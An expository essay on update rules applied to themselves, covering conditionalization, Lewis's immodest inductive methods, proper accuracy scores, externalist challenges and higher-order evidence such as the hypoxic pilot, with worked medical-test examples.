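# Update Rules Applied to Themselves, and How Updateless Agents Learn

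## What it means to apply an update rule to itself

An update rule specifies what an agent should believe after each piece of information it might receive. A doctor uses one when a test result comes back, for example. A decision procedure is a rule for choosing an act based on those beliefs. Both usually concern the outside world, but an agent can also use a rule to judge how accurate that same rule is, whether the agent's own reasoning has gone wrong, and whether it would do better with a different rule. Sometimes the answers support the rule, and sometimes an agent that follows the rule faithfully finds a reason to stop following it.

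### Degrees of belief and how they change

In this literature, a degree of belief, or credence, is a number between 0 (certainly false) and 1 (certainly true). Credences are usually required to behave like probabilities, which means that none is negative and that they add up to 1 across any set of mutually exclusive possibilities that covers every case. One traditional argument for this requirement uses bets. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* gives the example of someone with credence 0.75 in a claim and 0.30 in its denial. If her credences set the prices she will pay, she pays $75 for a ticket worth $100 if the claim is true, and $30 for a ticket worth $100 if it is false. Exactly one ticket pays out, so she spends $105 to get $100 whether or not the claim is true.

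The credences an agent holds before some information arrives are its prior, and those it holds afterwards are its posterior. The standard rule for getting from one to the other is conditionalization. When an agent learns E, and nothing more than E, its new credence in any hypothesis H should equal its old credence in H given E:

P_new(H) = P(H | E) = P(H and E) / P(E), provided P(E) is not 0.

The agent sets the probability of every possibility that E rules out to zero, then scales up the remaining probabilities by a common factor until they sum to 1. If one remaining possibility was twice as probable as another, it stays twice as probable, because scaling preserves ratios and E doesn't distinguish between the two.

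Suppose a patient has a certain condition with prior probability 0.5 and takes a test that is positive for 80% of people with the condition and negative for 80% of people without it. Before the test, the patient could have the condition and test positive (probability 0.4), have it and test negative (0.1), lack it and test positive (0.1), or lack it and test negative (0.4). A positive result rules out the two negative cases and leaves 0.4 and 0.1, which become 0.8 and 0.2 when rescaled to sum to 1. The posterior probability of the condition is therefore 0.8 after a positive result and, by the same arithmetic, 0.2 after a negative one.

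If the prior had been 0.1, the same positive result would have raised the probability only to about 0.31, and conditionalization does not settle what the prior should be. Suppose someone has seen a hundred ravens, all black. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that whether she should now be more confident that the next one will be black depends on the details of her prior. Some coherent priors would make her less confident. Subjective Bayesians accept any coherent prior, while objective Bayesians typically also require an agent to spread its credence evenly unless it has a reason not to. On either view, an agent can conditionalize correctly and still fail to learn from experience what most people would.

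### Acts, observations and policies

An agent uses its beliefs to choose between acts by comparing their expected utilities. A utility is a number that measures how much the agent values an outcome, and the expected utility of an act is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. Pettigrew (2023), in *On choosing how to choose*, gives a medical example. A patient has one of two illnesses and can take one of two medicines. The first medicine has utility 9 if he has the first illness and 3 if he has the second. The second medicine has utility 0 if he has the first illness and 10 if he has the second. If he is 40% confident that he has the first illness, the first medicine has an expected utility of (0.4 × 9) + (0.6 × 3) = 5.4 and the second has (0.4 × 0) + (0.6 × 10) = 6, so he should take the second medicine.

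Now combine this case with the test. Let the condition be the first illness, put its prior back to 0.5, and let the patient see the test result before he chooses. The result is an observation, and taking a medicine is an action. A policy is a complete plan that assigns an action to every observation the agent might make. With two possible observations and two actions there are four policies, and the patient can work out the expected utility of each before the test takes place:

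| Policy | Expected utility under the prior |
|---|---|
| First medicine if positive, second if negative | 7.9 |
| First medicine whatever the result | 6.0 |
| Second medicine whatever the result | 5.0 |
| Second medicine if positive, first if negative | 3.1 |

A patient who makes no plan, waits for the result and then updates will choose the same medicine as the best policy would. At a posterior of 0.8, the first medicine is worth 7.8 to him and the second 2, so he takes the first. At 0.2, they are worth 4.2 and 8, so he takes the second. The two methods agree because what he does after a positive result doesn't affect how he fares if the result is negative. When it does, the methods can disagree. Such cases are the reason for updateless decision theory, a family of procedures that judge each act as part of a policy, by the policy's expected utility under the prior.

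Decision theorists also disagree about which probabilities to use as weights. Evidential decision theory weights each outcome by its probability given that the agent performs the act, so in effect it evaluates an act by how good the news would be that she had performed it. Causal decision theory weights outcomes only by what the act might bring about, so a correlation between act and outcome that exists for some other reason doesn't affect the weights.

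The two theories agree about whether a student should study for an exam, since studying is both a sign of passing and a cause of it. They disagree in a case from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, a Prisoner's Dilemma between psychological twins. Two isolated players each choose whether to cooperate. Each does better by refusing, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both refuse. Because the twins think alike, one twin's cooperation is strong evidence that the other cooperates too, but it doesn't cause the other to cooperate. The evidential theory therefore favours cooperating, while the causal theory favours refusing.

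### Three ways a rule can undermine itself

Pettigrew calls a decision theory self-recommending if someone using it to choose among decision theories could permissibly choose it, and self-undermining otherwise. An update rule fails a similar test if an available rival ranks higher by the rule's own standards. Pettigrew's later lecture, *Choosing from a point of view* (2025), explains the idea in terms of delegation. Someone expects to be offered a £10 bet on a tennis player but does not yet know the price. If she maximizes expected utility and gives the player a one-in-three chance, she would happily let another maximizer with the same credence decide for her, but nobody else. If she instead gives bad outcomes extra weight, as some theories of risk allow, she would not leave the decision even to someone exactly like herself.

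Passing the test is little evidence that a theory is correct, since a theory that permits every option passes. But Pettigrew argues that no theory that fails can be correct. If a self-undermining theory were correct, it would be true that using it is irrational, and he finds it absurd that using the correct account of rationality could be irrational. He is considering ideal agents, and leaves aside theories too complicated for their users to apply.

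"Self-undermining" has at least three meanings in this literature, though, and an argument about one of them need not carry over to the others.

One way to apply an update rule to itself is to ask how accurate it judges itself to be. Suppose a man keeps his appointments by memory, and he remembers that whenever his memory and his diary disagreed, the diary was right. If he trusts his memory on this too, he has to conclude that the diary is the better guide. In *Immodest Inductive Methods* (1971), David Lewis called a method "immodest" if, by its own estimate, no rival is more accurate, and he thought it unreasonable to adopt any other kind. The man's memory fails that condition. Yet a method that meets it can look suspicious too. In *How to disagree about how to disagree* (2010), Elga imagines a reader of a consumer magazine who complains that the editors are rigorous about toasters and cars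 but have rated their own magazine the best of its kind for twenty-eight years in a row.

A rule can also lower its user's confidence that the rule is correct. Suppose a woman makes it a rule to move towards the opinion of sensible friends whenever they disagree with her, and they then tell her that this is a bad rule. If she follows it, she has to become less confident in the rule itself. Philosophers who hold conciliatory views of disagreement, on which one should move towards the opinions of equally good judges, face the same problem when other philosophers reject those views. *Epistemic Modesty Defended* (2013) addresses this problem.

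Someone can lose confidence in a rule without expecting a rival to be more accurate. Christensen (2026), in *Thoroughly Modest Believing*, describes a philosophy student, Modini, who tempers her opinions in light of her own fallibility. Some senior students, whom she has reason to think more expert, persuade her that a rational person would ignore such evidence and trust her own mind. She keeps tempering her opinions because she expects that ignoring her fallibility would make them less accurate. So she doubts that her method is rational but still prefers it to the rival on grounds of accuracy. Christensen thinks that not everyone in her position could give this defence.

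The remaining sense is about what the rule's user stands to gain. A shopkeeper agrees to a request for a discount whenever the sale is worth more to her than the reduction. Her regular customers have noticed, and now all of them ask. Each decision makes sense when she makes it, and none of her beliefs is false, but she would earn more if she put up a sign refusing all discounts.

*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) gives the decision theorist's version. An agent that follows causal decision theory is about to play a Prisoner's Dilemma against a copy of itself, and it can change its decision procedure first. Once the copy exists, nothing the agent does will affect it, so both will defect. But if the agent changes its procedure before it is copied, the copy will inherit the change. By the standards of causal decision theory, the agent should therefore stop using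 causal decision theory before it is copied.

People disagree about how much this counts against the theory. Yudkowsky and Soares, in *Functional Decision Theory* (2017), expect the correct decision theory to endorse its own use. They grant that a theory whose users should abandon it at the first opportunity at least exposes its own flaws, but they don't consider it a strong candidate for the true account of rational choice. Defenders of the causal theory reply, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, that it can be rational to cultivate a disposition to act in a certain way even though the act itself is irrational. On that view, the shopkeeper may do well to put up her sign, but it would still be foolish to turn away a profitable sale that nobody else will hear about. This reply is consistent, but it separates the question of which act is best now from the question of which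 procedure is best to have, so a theory meant to settle both at once cannot use it.

### What an agent can learn from its own reasoning

All these examples depend on the agent having some information about itself, and part of that information comes from its own thinking. For example, an accountant adding up a column of figures may notice that she has been making mistakes all evening. She may reach the total, or she may realise, knowing her habits, that she is about to sign off whatever figure she gets. Her beliefs may have to change in each case even though no new receipt has arrived, and conditionalization handles the three cases very differently.

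The slips are higher-order evidence, which is evidence about how reliable one's own reasoning is rather than about its subject matter. In an everyday example from Christensen, a teacher learns that people like him tend to mark a paper differently depending on the name at the top. He has never caught himself doing it. If he declined to mark anonymously because his grades seem accurate to him, he would be ignoring evidence about whether that impression is reliable. Roush (2017) observes in *Epistemic Self-Doubt* that doubting someone else's competence to judge raises no logical problem. Doubt about oneself is harder to accommodate, because the teacher still has the same evidence about the papers, and it supports whatever grades it supported before. The doubt can also extend beyond a single judgement. In *A modesty proposal*, Carr (2019) distinguishes uncertainty about which priors are rational,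 about whether one's update policy is rational, and about what one's evidence is.

The accountant's total poses a different problem. She learns something by calculating it, but the standard theory implies that she can't, because the total follows from the entries and the theory assumes that an agent already gives credence 1 to every logical truth. The best-known case is from 1915, when Einstein worked out that general relativity entails the odd motion of Mercury's orbit, which astronomers had known about for at least fifty years. He rightly became more confident in his theory without making any new observation. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (2023) starts from this gap between ideal and real reasoners. In most realistic problems, the calculations that Bayesian decision theory demands are intractable, so the theory gives a real reasoner no usable recommendation. The paper proposes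 a standard that a limited agent can meet: over a long series of decision problems, it should learn to solve them approximately optimally in the limit.

An agent that knows what it will choose can have trouble choosing. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes an agent that can take either $5 or $10 and cares only about money. If the agent is certain that it will take the $5, it assigns probability 0 to taking the $10. The probability of any result given that it takes the $10 is then 0 divided by 0, which is undefined, so the agent cannot use conditional probabilities to compare its options. Predicting another agent's choice raises a similar problem because, as *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* points out, that agent may have an interest in proving the prediction wrong.

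Can an update rule survive being applied to itself if its user may discover in the process that her reasoning was poor, that the calculation gives a different result, or that her choice is effectively already made? Updateless decision theory raises another question, which is whether an agent that never changes its prior learns anything. Such an agent keeps judging its acts by the prior, however much it observes. The patient who settled on a policy before his test will take one medicine after a positive result and the other after a negative one, but he chose both parts of that plan using the same probability of 0.5.

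## When an update rule rates itself as the most accurate

David Lewis set up his test for someone looking for an inductive method to trust, meaning any systematic way of letting evidence fix one's degrees of belief. Such a method can estimate anything that has a numerical value, including the speed of a racehorse and the accuracy of an inductive method. Someone who wants accurate beliefs should pick the method with the highest estimated accuracy, just as she might bet on the horse with the highest estimated speed. But she needs an inductive method to make the estimates, and different methods can produce different rankings.

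In *Immodest Inductive Methods*, a method "recommends" whichever method it ranks highest, so an immodest method is one that recommends itself. Lewis did not think immodesty alone was a reason to trust a method. He borrowed an example of a fortune-teller who wonders whether crystal-gazing is reliable, looks into her crystal ball and sees the answer "Yes". A lack of immodesty matters more, because someone who trusts a method that recommends a rival should switch to that rival, and she can stop switching only when she reaches an immodest method. Lewis therefore called immodesty "a necessary condition for stable trust".

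### Lewis's result and Spielman's correction

Lewis applied the test to a family of methods that the philosopher Rudolf Carnap had studied. Suppose that every object belongs to one of k kinds, and that a sample of s objects contains s_i objects of kind i. The probability that the next object is of kind i is then

P(next is kind i | sample) = (s_i + λ/k) / (s + λ).

This is the share of kind i in the sample after the user has added λ imaginary objects, spread evenly over the kinds. The number λ (lambda) measures caution. If seven of ten observed ravens are black and the only two kinds are black and not black, the probability that the next raven is black is 0.7 when λ is 0, about 0.67 when λ is 2, and 0.6 when λ is 10. If λ is infinite, the probability stays at 0.5 whatever anyone observes.

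To measure accuracy, Lewis took over Carnap's own standard, which was the average squared error of a method's estimates of how common each kind is in the whole population. He averaged over all samples of a fixed size. Under this measure, the λ that a method recommends depends only on how uneven it estimates the population to be. Let S be its estimate of the sum of the squared shares of the kinds. S is 1/k if the kinds are equally common and 1 if everything belongs to a single kind. The recommended value is then

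λ' = (1 − S) / (S − 1/k).

The imaginary objects are spread evenly, so they improve the estimates when the population is even and worsen them when it isn't. A method that estimates the population to be uneven therefore recommends a small λ. Lewis proved that for any fully described sample, exactly one λ recommends itself. At first this seems to completely solve the problem of choosing a method, since only one λ qualifies.

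Unfortunately, when the sample is empty or all of one kind, the only method that rates itself as the most accurate is λ = 0. After a single black raven, this method makes its user certain that the next raven will be black. Before any observation, it makes her certain that any two objects are of the same kind. Yet every more cautious method recommends moving towards λ = 0. With no evidence and a population of N objects, Lewis's equations imply that method λ recommends λ(N − 1)/(N + λ), which is smaller than λ whenever λ is above zero. If there are 16 objects, a user who starts at λ = 2 should switch to about 1.67, then to about 1.42, and so on towards zero.

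Lewis kept the test and blamed either the accuracy measure or the narrow choice of methods. He also considered leaving out samples that did not include the evidence already in hand, since errors in cases that cannot arise do not seem to matter. But he thought this would not help someone who had no evidence yet.

In his reply, *Lewis on Immodest Inductive Models* (1972), Stephen Spielman traced the result to a conceptual error in Lewis's equations. He argued that an estimate of a method's accuracy should ignore how the method would do in circumstances that the evidence rules out. With this correction, he showed that all the admissible lambda-methods are immodest, and he concluded that the test has no value. Lewis set out the correction in *Spielman and Lewis on Inductive Immodesty* (1974) and credited Spielman with proving that it makes every lambda-method immodest on any evidence.

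Spielman was right that such a test can't be used to choose λ, since every lambda-method passes it. It could still rule out other methods, though. Lambda-methods have different priors, but they all update by conditionalizing. So it matters whether someone who shares one of these priors but updates in another way would fail the test. Answering that requires a more general account of accuracy.

### Scores that reward honest credences

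The modern arguments begin with epistemic utility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* (2011) defines this as the purely epistemic value of having certain beliefs in a given state of the world. Here that value is accuracy, and one common measure is squared error. A person with credence c in a claim receives a penalty of (1 − c)² if the claim is true and c² if it is false.

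Suppose that someone gives the claim probability p and wonders how well a credence of c would do. The penalty she expects is

p(1 − c)² + (1 − p)c² = p(1 − p) + (c − p)².

Only the last term depends on c, and it is zero when c equals p, so she expects her own credence to do better than any other number. A score is strictly proper if this holds for every set of credences that obeys the laws of probability. Under a strictly proper score, every coherent believer is immodest in Lewis's sense, however odd her prior.

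Other scores can favor abandoning one's own credence. Suppose the penalty is the distance from the truth, so that a credence of 0.8 is penalized 0.2 if the claim is true and 0.8 if it is false. Someone with credence 0.8 then expects a penalty of 0.32 from keeping it, but only 0.2 from declaring herself certain. By that standard, she should switch to certainty as soon as she forms her opinion. This is a reason to reject the score, but it also shows that choosing a strictly proper score builds in part of the conclusion. Coherent beliefs come out immodest because people who thought such beliefs should be immodest chose a score that makes them so. A result about how to change beliefs needs a further argument.

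Squared error can also get worse when someone learns a truth. Suppose a detective gives probability 0.1 to the guilty suspect and 0.45 to each of two innocent ones. She then learns, correctly, that one of the innocent suspects has an alibi. Conditionalizing raises the guilty suspect to about 0.18 and the remaining innocent one to about 0.82. Her total squared error across the three suspects grows from 1.215 to about 1.34, although she has only eliminated a false possibility. The philosopher Schwarz is inclined to agree with Peter Lewis and Don Fallis that such cases reveal a flaw in the popular measures of accuracy. He thinks that conditionalizing on a truth surely improves a person's beliefs, and that an adequate score should reflect the improvement. The example doesn't contradict the theorems below, which concern the accuracy someone can expect before she learns anything, but it makes it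 less clear that the scores they use measure what a seeker of truth cares about.

Immodesty is also compatible with deferring to other people. The patient from earlier gives his condition a probability of 0.5, but now his doctor has seen the test result. The test is right 80% of the time, so he knows that her credence is either 0.8 or 0.2, but not which. He expects a squared error of 0.25 from his own credence and 0.16 from hers. He can rate her credence above his own because a strictly proper score guarantees only that he prefers his credence to any particular number he could adopt instead, and he can't adopt hers without knowing which number it is. Once she tells him it is 0.8, he adopts it and no longer expects her to be more accurate.

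### Why the prior favours conditionalization

Peter M. Brown published the first version of the main argument in 1976, stated in terms of practical success. Pettigrew (2012) gives the proof in *Bayesian epistemology III*. In the proof, an agent will learn exactly one of several propositions, E_1 to E_n, and then choose an act. Before she learns which, she compares update rules by the acts they would lead her to choose. She calculates a rule's expected utility under her prior by summing over all possible states of the world.

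She can split this sum into one part for each E_i. Within that part, conditionalizing divides every prior probability by the same number, P(E_i), so it doesn't change which act is best. A conditionalizer who learns E_i therefore chooses an act that makes that part as large as possible. No other rule can make any part larger, so none can make the total larger. *Accuracy-based argument for Conditionalization* (2013) explains that conditionalization always maximizes expected utility in this setting and is sometimes the only rule that does. Another rule can tie with it if the two would lead to the same acts.

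Greaves and Wallace (2006), in *Justifying conditionalisation*, replaced the utility of acts with the epistemic utility of beliefs. The proof is nearly the same, except that the agent now "chooses" a set of credences after each E_i. Under a strictly proper score, P(· | E_i) has higher expected accuracy, calculated with P(· | E_i), than any other set of credences. Conditionalization is therefore the only rule that maximizes expected accuracy, apart from differences in cases with probability zero.

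The patient can check this for his own test. He compares three rules before he takes it:

| Rule | Credence after a positive result | Credence after a negative result | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditionalize | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.16 |
| Jump further than the evidence warrants | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.1825 |
| Ignore the test | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

Under the prior, the condition has probability 0.8 after a positive result, so a credence of 0.95 has an expected error of 0.8 × 0.05² + 0.2 × 0.95² = 0.1825. The calculation for a negative result is symmetrical. Jumping has a lower expected error than ignoring the test but a higher one than conditionalizing.

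The ranking depends on who does the rating and when. Once the patient has jumped to 0.95, he expects an error of only 0.0475 from his new credence and 0.07 from a credence of 0.8, so he is immodest again and sees nothing to correct. The theorem therefore shows which plan he should make before the test, but it doesn't obviously show that he should follow that plan afterwards.

Hannes Leitgeb and Pettigrew proposed an argument that also covers the later moment. They hold that someone who has just learned E should still weight possibilities by her prior, but count only those in which E is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Proof of Theorem 12* shows that conditionalizing on E then does better than any other response. Pettigrew came to doubt the argument and later returned to it in *Reviving an old argument for Conditionalization* (2023). The disputed step is weighting by the prior.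 Someone who has already jumped to 0.95 no longer holds those probabilities, and strict propriety alone gives him no reason to judge his beliefs by them.

Pettigrew and Briggs (2018) give a different argument, based on dominance, in *An Accuracy‐Dominance Argument for Conditionalization*. One option dominates another if it does better in every possible state of the world, so dominance doesn't depend on the probabilities anyone gives those states.

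### Free information, bets and future beliefs

The statistician I. J. Good's theorem that free information never lowers expected utility also follows from Brown's proof, because ignoring the information is one of the rules on the agent's list, and conditionalizing does at least as well as any of them. The patient's best policy was worth 7.9 with the test and 6 without it, so he should be willing to give up to 1.9 units of utility to take it. The theorem assumes that the payoffs of his acts don't depend on whether he looked. If other people react to what he knows, free information can leave him worse off.

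Sometimes information has no practical value. If the test were right only 55% of the time, a negative result would lower the patient's credence to 0.45, and the first medicine would still be slightly better for him than the second. He would therefore take the first medicine whatever the result. His expected squared error would still fall, from 0.25 to 0.2475. *Conditionalization, cogency, and cognitive value* uses this kind of purely cognitive value to explain why someone should do an experiment that has no practical consequences. If cognitive value meets a condition the paper calls cogency, an experiment is worth doing if it could change what she thinks.

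A second argument for conditionalization relies on betting instead of accuracy. David Lewis devised it, and Paul Teller first published it. Suppose the patient plans to raise his probability of having the condition to 0.95 after a positive result, and a bookmaker knows this. Before the test, she offers him two bets that he considers fair. First, he sells her a ticket for $80 that pays $100 if he has the condition, and he refunds the $80 if the test is negative. Second, he pays her $5 for a ticket that pays $10 if the test is positive. If the test is positive, she then offers to sell him a $100 ticket on the condition for $95, which he considers fair because his probability is now 0.95.

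If the test is positive, the two $100 tickets cancel out. He has lost $15 on them and gained $5 on the side bet, so he is down $10. If the test is negative, he gets no further offer and has lost $5 on the side bet. He loses either way, although the bookmaker knew nothing about his health that he didn't. If he had planned to move less than conditionalization requires, she could have taken the opposite side of the bets on the condition. The argument shows that his plan conflicts with his present conditional credences. A patient who has no plan and simply finds his credence at 0.95 after the test gives the bookmaker nothing to exploit in advance.

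Conditionalization also connects present beliefs with expected future ones. *Updating for Externalists* (Gallow 2018) uses a form of Bas van Fraassen's reflection principle, on which someone's credence in a claim should equal the average of the credences she might have after learning something, weighted by how likely she is to end up with each. The patient satisfies it, because 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5. If he were sure that his credence would be 0.8 after the test whatever it showed, he should either move to 0.8 now or doubt the process that would take him there. An agent can have good reason to doubt that process, for example if she expects to reason badly.

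In this form, the principle is weaker than conditionalization. The patient who plans to jump to 0.95 or 0.05 also satisfies it, since those numbers average 0.5 too. He violates a stronger version, which requires his credence that he has the condition, given that his future credence will be 0.95, to be 0.95. By his prior it is only 0.8. Easwaran's *Expected Accuracy Supports Conditionalization-and Conglomerability and Reflection* connects these requirements with the accuracy argument and extends that argument to cases with infinitely many possibilities.

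### When the agent cannot tell what it has learned

The Greaves–Wallace theorem depends on three assumptions about the agent's situation. The possible observations must form a partition, which means that exactly one of the propositions she might learn is true. She must be able to tell which one she has learned, so that she can respond to it. And her beliefs must not affect what they are about, as a patient's confidence does when it helps him recover, because the proof uses the same probabilities for the states of the world whichever credences she adopts.

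The first two can fail in ordinary cases. Schoenfield (2017), in *Conditionalization Does Not (in General) Maximize Expected Accuracy*, imagines turning on a radio and learning that it is raining in Singapore. That could be true even if she learned something else or nothing at all, so the things she might learn don't form a partition. The same problem arises if she learns instead that the radio is reporting rain, because the radio might be reporting rain while she hears only static. It also arises if she learns about her experience of hearing the report, because she might fail to notice that the reporter had a British accent or paused before "Singapore". For the assumption to hold, she would have to be certain in advance that nothing of the kind she might learn could be true without her learning it.

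A game with three cups shows how much this can matter. A ball is equally likely to be under any of them, and a player guesses cup 2. The host then lifts an empty cup from the other two, tossing a coin to choose if both are empty. If he lifts cup 1 and the player conditionalizes only on the fact that cup 1 is empty, her credence that the ball is under cup 2 rises from 1/3 to 1/2. It would likewise rise to 1/2 if he lifted cup 3. The propositions "cup 1 is empty" and "cup 3 is empty" overlap, since both are true if the ball is under cup 2.

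Schoenfield's solution is to conditionalize on having learned E, instead of on E. The host would certainly have lifted cup 1 if the ball were under cup 3, but would have lifted it only half the time if the ball were under cup 2. When the player conditionalizes on having learned that cup 1 is empty, she should therefore give cup 3 a credence of 2/3 and leave cup 2 at 1/3. By her prior, the expected squared error of her credence in cup 2 is about 0.22 if she follows this rule and 0.25 if she conditionalizes on cup 1 being empty. Schoenfield proves that her rule maximizes expected accuracy in general. It agrees with ordinary conditionalization whenever the agent is certain that she will learn E if and only if E is true.

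The drawback is that anyone who learns something must become certain that she has learned it. Schoenfield discusses Aaron Bronfman's suggestion for avoiding this, which is to compare only rules that an agent can competently carry out. She thinks this leads to a messy standard that depends on each agent's limitations. Greaves and Wallace had asked how an ideal reasoner would process her information, and such a reasoner could easily attach "I learned that" to a proposition.

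Gallow thinks an agent may not always be able to tell what her evidence is. Someone who glimpses the hand of an unmarked clock can tell roughly where it is pointing, but may not be able to tell exactly which positions her glimpse has ruled out. Philosophers who accept such cases are called externalists about evidence. If the player in the cups game were in this situation, conditionalizing would raise her credence in cup 2 from 1/3 to 1/2 whatever happened.

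She could use this to believe whatever she liked. In an example that Gallow takes from Bernhard Salow, someone with a credence of 1/3 that she is popular asks a friend who knows the truth to put a ball under cup 2 if she is, and otherwise to flip a coin to choose between cups 1 and 3. The friend then shows her that cup 1 or cup 3 is empty, but never shows her what is under cup 2. Conditionalizing on that cup being empty raises her credence that she is popular to 1/2. If they repeat the procedure, her credence rises to 2/3, then 4/5, then 8/9, whether or not she is popular. Salow concludes that evidence must always reveal what it is. Gallow instead keeps externalism and rejects conditionalization.

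Gallow considers a defence of conditionalization that he draws from Elga's work. Before the experiment, the player knows that her rational future self will have responded correctly to her evidence. Her later self can't be sure that she has, so perhaps the earlier self shouldn't defer to her. But the later self can work out that a credence of 1/2 in cup 2 would be the right response to either possibility. Her doubt concerns the other two cups, so it gives her earlier self no reason to distrust that credence.

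His own rule allows for mistakes in responding to evidence. Suppose a clock hand can be in one of four positions, each equally likely. The agent responds to the correct position 80% of the time and to each neighbouring position 10% of the time, without noticing her mistakes. She can choose what credences to adopt after each response, but she cannot choose to respond correctly. Gallow's rule is

new P(H) = Σ_f P(H | experience shows f) × P(experience shows f | the agent responds as if to e).

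The sum runs over everything that experience might show. If she responds as if to position 2, she gives position 2 a credence of 0.8 and positions 1 and 3 a credence of 0.1 each. Her expected squared error, added up over the four positions, is then 0.34, compared with 0.40 if she became certain of position 2. She is also unsure of her own beliefs, and thinks it only 66% likely that she responded as if to position 2. Gallow proves that this rule maximizes expected accuracy among the strategies available to her, given a strictly proper score that adds up errors claim by claim. The rule also satisfies the reflection principle, so nobody can use it to raise her confidence in a claim whether or not it is true. For an agent who is certain that she will respond correctly, it reduces to Schoenfield's rule.

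The betting argument runs into the same difficulty. A 2018 talk abstract in the University of Oxford's *The Jowett Society (Week 2, MT18)* identifies two conditions, transparency and reflectiveness, that a plan must meet to be safe from such bets, and argues that the betting argument is in tension with externalism. Zendejas Medina, in *Just as Planned*, tries to resolve the difficulty using the fact that the betting and accuracy arguments both assess plans. Schultheis, in *Accurate Updating*, thinks the conflict is real, although the usual argument for it relies on assumptions that externalists reject. On her view, externalists must deny either that conditionalization is the rational way to update or that the rational way to update is the one that maximizes expected accuracy.

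## Evidence that one's own reasoning is unreliable

An agent who knows exactly what she has learned can still draw the wrong conclusion from it, and sometimes she has evidence that she has made this mistake. David Hume thought that consistently accounting for this possibility would leave nobody with any beliefs.

### Hume's regress

In *Of scepticism with regard to reason*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature*, Hume starts with mathematics, whose rules are infallible but are applied by people who make mistakes. Anyone who completes a proof should therefore check her conclusion against the record of how often her understanding has misled her, so even a proof gives her only a probability. Mathematicians behave as if they accept this. According to Mattey's summary of the passage in *Notes on Hume's Treatise*, they gradually become more confident in a proof as they double-check it, ask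 their peers and see how others respond to its publication.

But the check is another judgement by the same fallible mind, so it needs a check too, and so does every check after it. Hume held that each new doubt reduces the remaining confidence, and that no finite amount of confidence could survive endless reductions. He concluded that people go on believing because it is in their nature, since reasoning alone would leave them with no beliefs.

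Most later philosophers were unimpressed by the argument. *Scepticism with regard to Reason*, a paper on its reception, quotes David Stove, who called it "one of the worst arguments ever to impose itself on a man of genius". Thomas Reid also attacked it, although he agreed with Hume that reason cannot be defended by reason.

The regress looks convincing when confidence levels are multiplied. Suppose a mathematician is 0.9 confident in a theorem and 0.9 confident that she assessed it properly. Multiplying the two gives 0.81. A second check, also at 0.9, lowers this to about 0.73, and twenty-one checks lower it to below 0.1.

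This calculation wrongly treats the theorem as false whenever her assessment was faulty, but a faulty assessment can be too low as well as too high. Suppose she thinks her reliability on proofs of this kind is equally likely to be 0.8 or 1.0. Her confidence should then be (0.5 × 0.8) + (0.5 × 1.0) = 0.9, which is where she started. If she then doubts that the two figures are equally likely, her confidence should stay at 0.9 as long as her doubt doesn't favour one of them.

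Briggs (2009), in *Partial Belief and Expert Testimony*, discusses Green and Hitchcock's character Rational Joe, who is in this position. Joe knows that he sometimes misjudges how strongly his evidence supports a claim, but he expects his overestimates and underestimates to cancel out. In a stranger case from Carr, Jane has a credence of 0.5 in a hypothesis when a reliable friend tells her that her tea almost certainly contained "agnosticillin", a drug that makes people's credences too high or too low without their noticing. Jane has no more reason to raise her credence than to lower it, so she leaves it at 0.5, but she can't be sure that 0.5 is rational. If her evidence supported 0.7, she should have been at 0.7 before she heard about the drug and should have stayed there afterwards.

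Hume's conclusion would follow if the errors were always on the side of overconfidence. Suppose that each time the mathematician checks her reasoning, she finds a 10% chance that it was no more reliable than a coin toss. Her confidence falls from 0.9 to (0.9 × 0.9) + (0.1 × 0.5) = 0.86, then to about 0.82, and eventually approaches 0.5, which on a yes-or-no question amounts to having no opinion. But she would need new evidence of this kind at every step. People have records of how often they get sums wrong, but hardly anyone has a record of how often they misjudge that error rate, and such a record might show that they overestimate it.

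### The pilot short of oxygen

Sometimes the evidence does point to error in one direction. The standard example, which Christensen credits to Elga, is hypoxia, or lack of oxygen. Hypoxic people make many mistakes while feeling clear-headed. A pilot might work out from her instruments that she has enough fuel to reach a distant airport, with a credence of 0.95, which the data support. Then she notices that the cabin is low on oxygen, and she knows that pilots in this state who reach such a conclusion are right only 60% of the time. Under a calibration rule, her confidence in a conclusion should equal the expected reliability of the reasoning behind it, so she should drop to 0.6.

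Lack of oxygen is a peculiar reason to doubt that the fuel will last because, unlike a leak in the tank, it has no effect on the fuel. An air traffic controller with the same data and plenty of oxygen should stay 0.95 confident that the fuel will last, even if he knows about the pilot's condition. An ideal reasoner who conditionalized on both the data and the oxygen level would also stay at 0.95, because given the data, the oxygen level is no further evidence about the fuel.

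To get 0.6, the pilot has to set the data aside and treat her conclusion like a reading from a faulty instrument. Christensen has defended a principle called Independence, which requires something like this. It says that someone assessing a challenge to one of her beliefs may not rely on the reasoning that led her to that belief. Without that restriction, the pilot could argue that the fuel will last, that she concluded it would, and that the thin air has therefore not impaired her reasoning. She could dismiss any warning about her reasoning in the same way.

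Before takeoff, she can reach 0.6 without such a principle. Briggs gives a formula for someone who expects her later self to reason badly:

P_now(A | later credence in A is r) = r − D_r.

D_r is the amount by which she expects r to exceed the credence she would have if she conditionalized on true evidence. Briggs's principle, Distorted Reflection, corrects the reflection principle for expected errors by subtracting D_r from r. Suppose you are 90% sure that your friend Persi, a magician, knows how a fair coin has landed, but you know he will convince you that he knows whether or not he does. If he tells you it landed heads, you will become certain of heads. Before he speaks, your credence in heads, given that he will say heads, should be only 0.95. That is 0.9 for the chance that he knows, plus 0.05 for the chance that he is guessing and happens to be right. D_r is therefore 1 − 0.95 = 0.05.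 For the pilot, planning on the ground for a flight in thin air, D_r is 0.95 − 0.6 = 0.35.

The formula follows from the probability laws, but it doesn't determine how large D_r is. She has to learn that from experience with hypoxic pilots. The formula also describes what she should think now about a later opinion, so it doesn't by itself imply that she should ignore the data once she has them in front of her.

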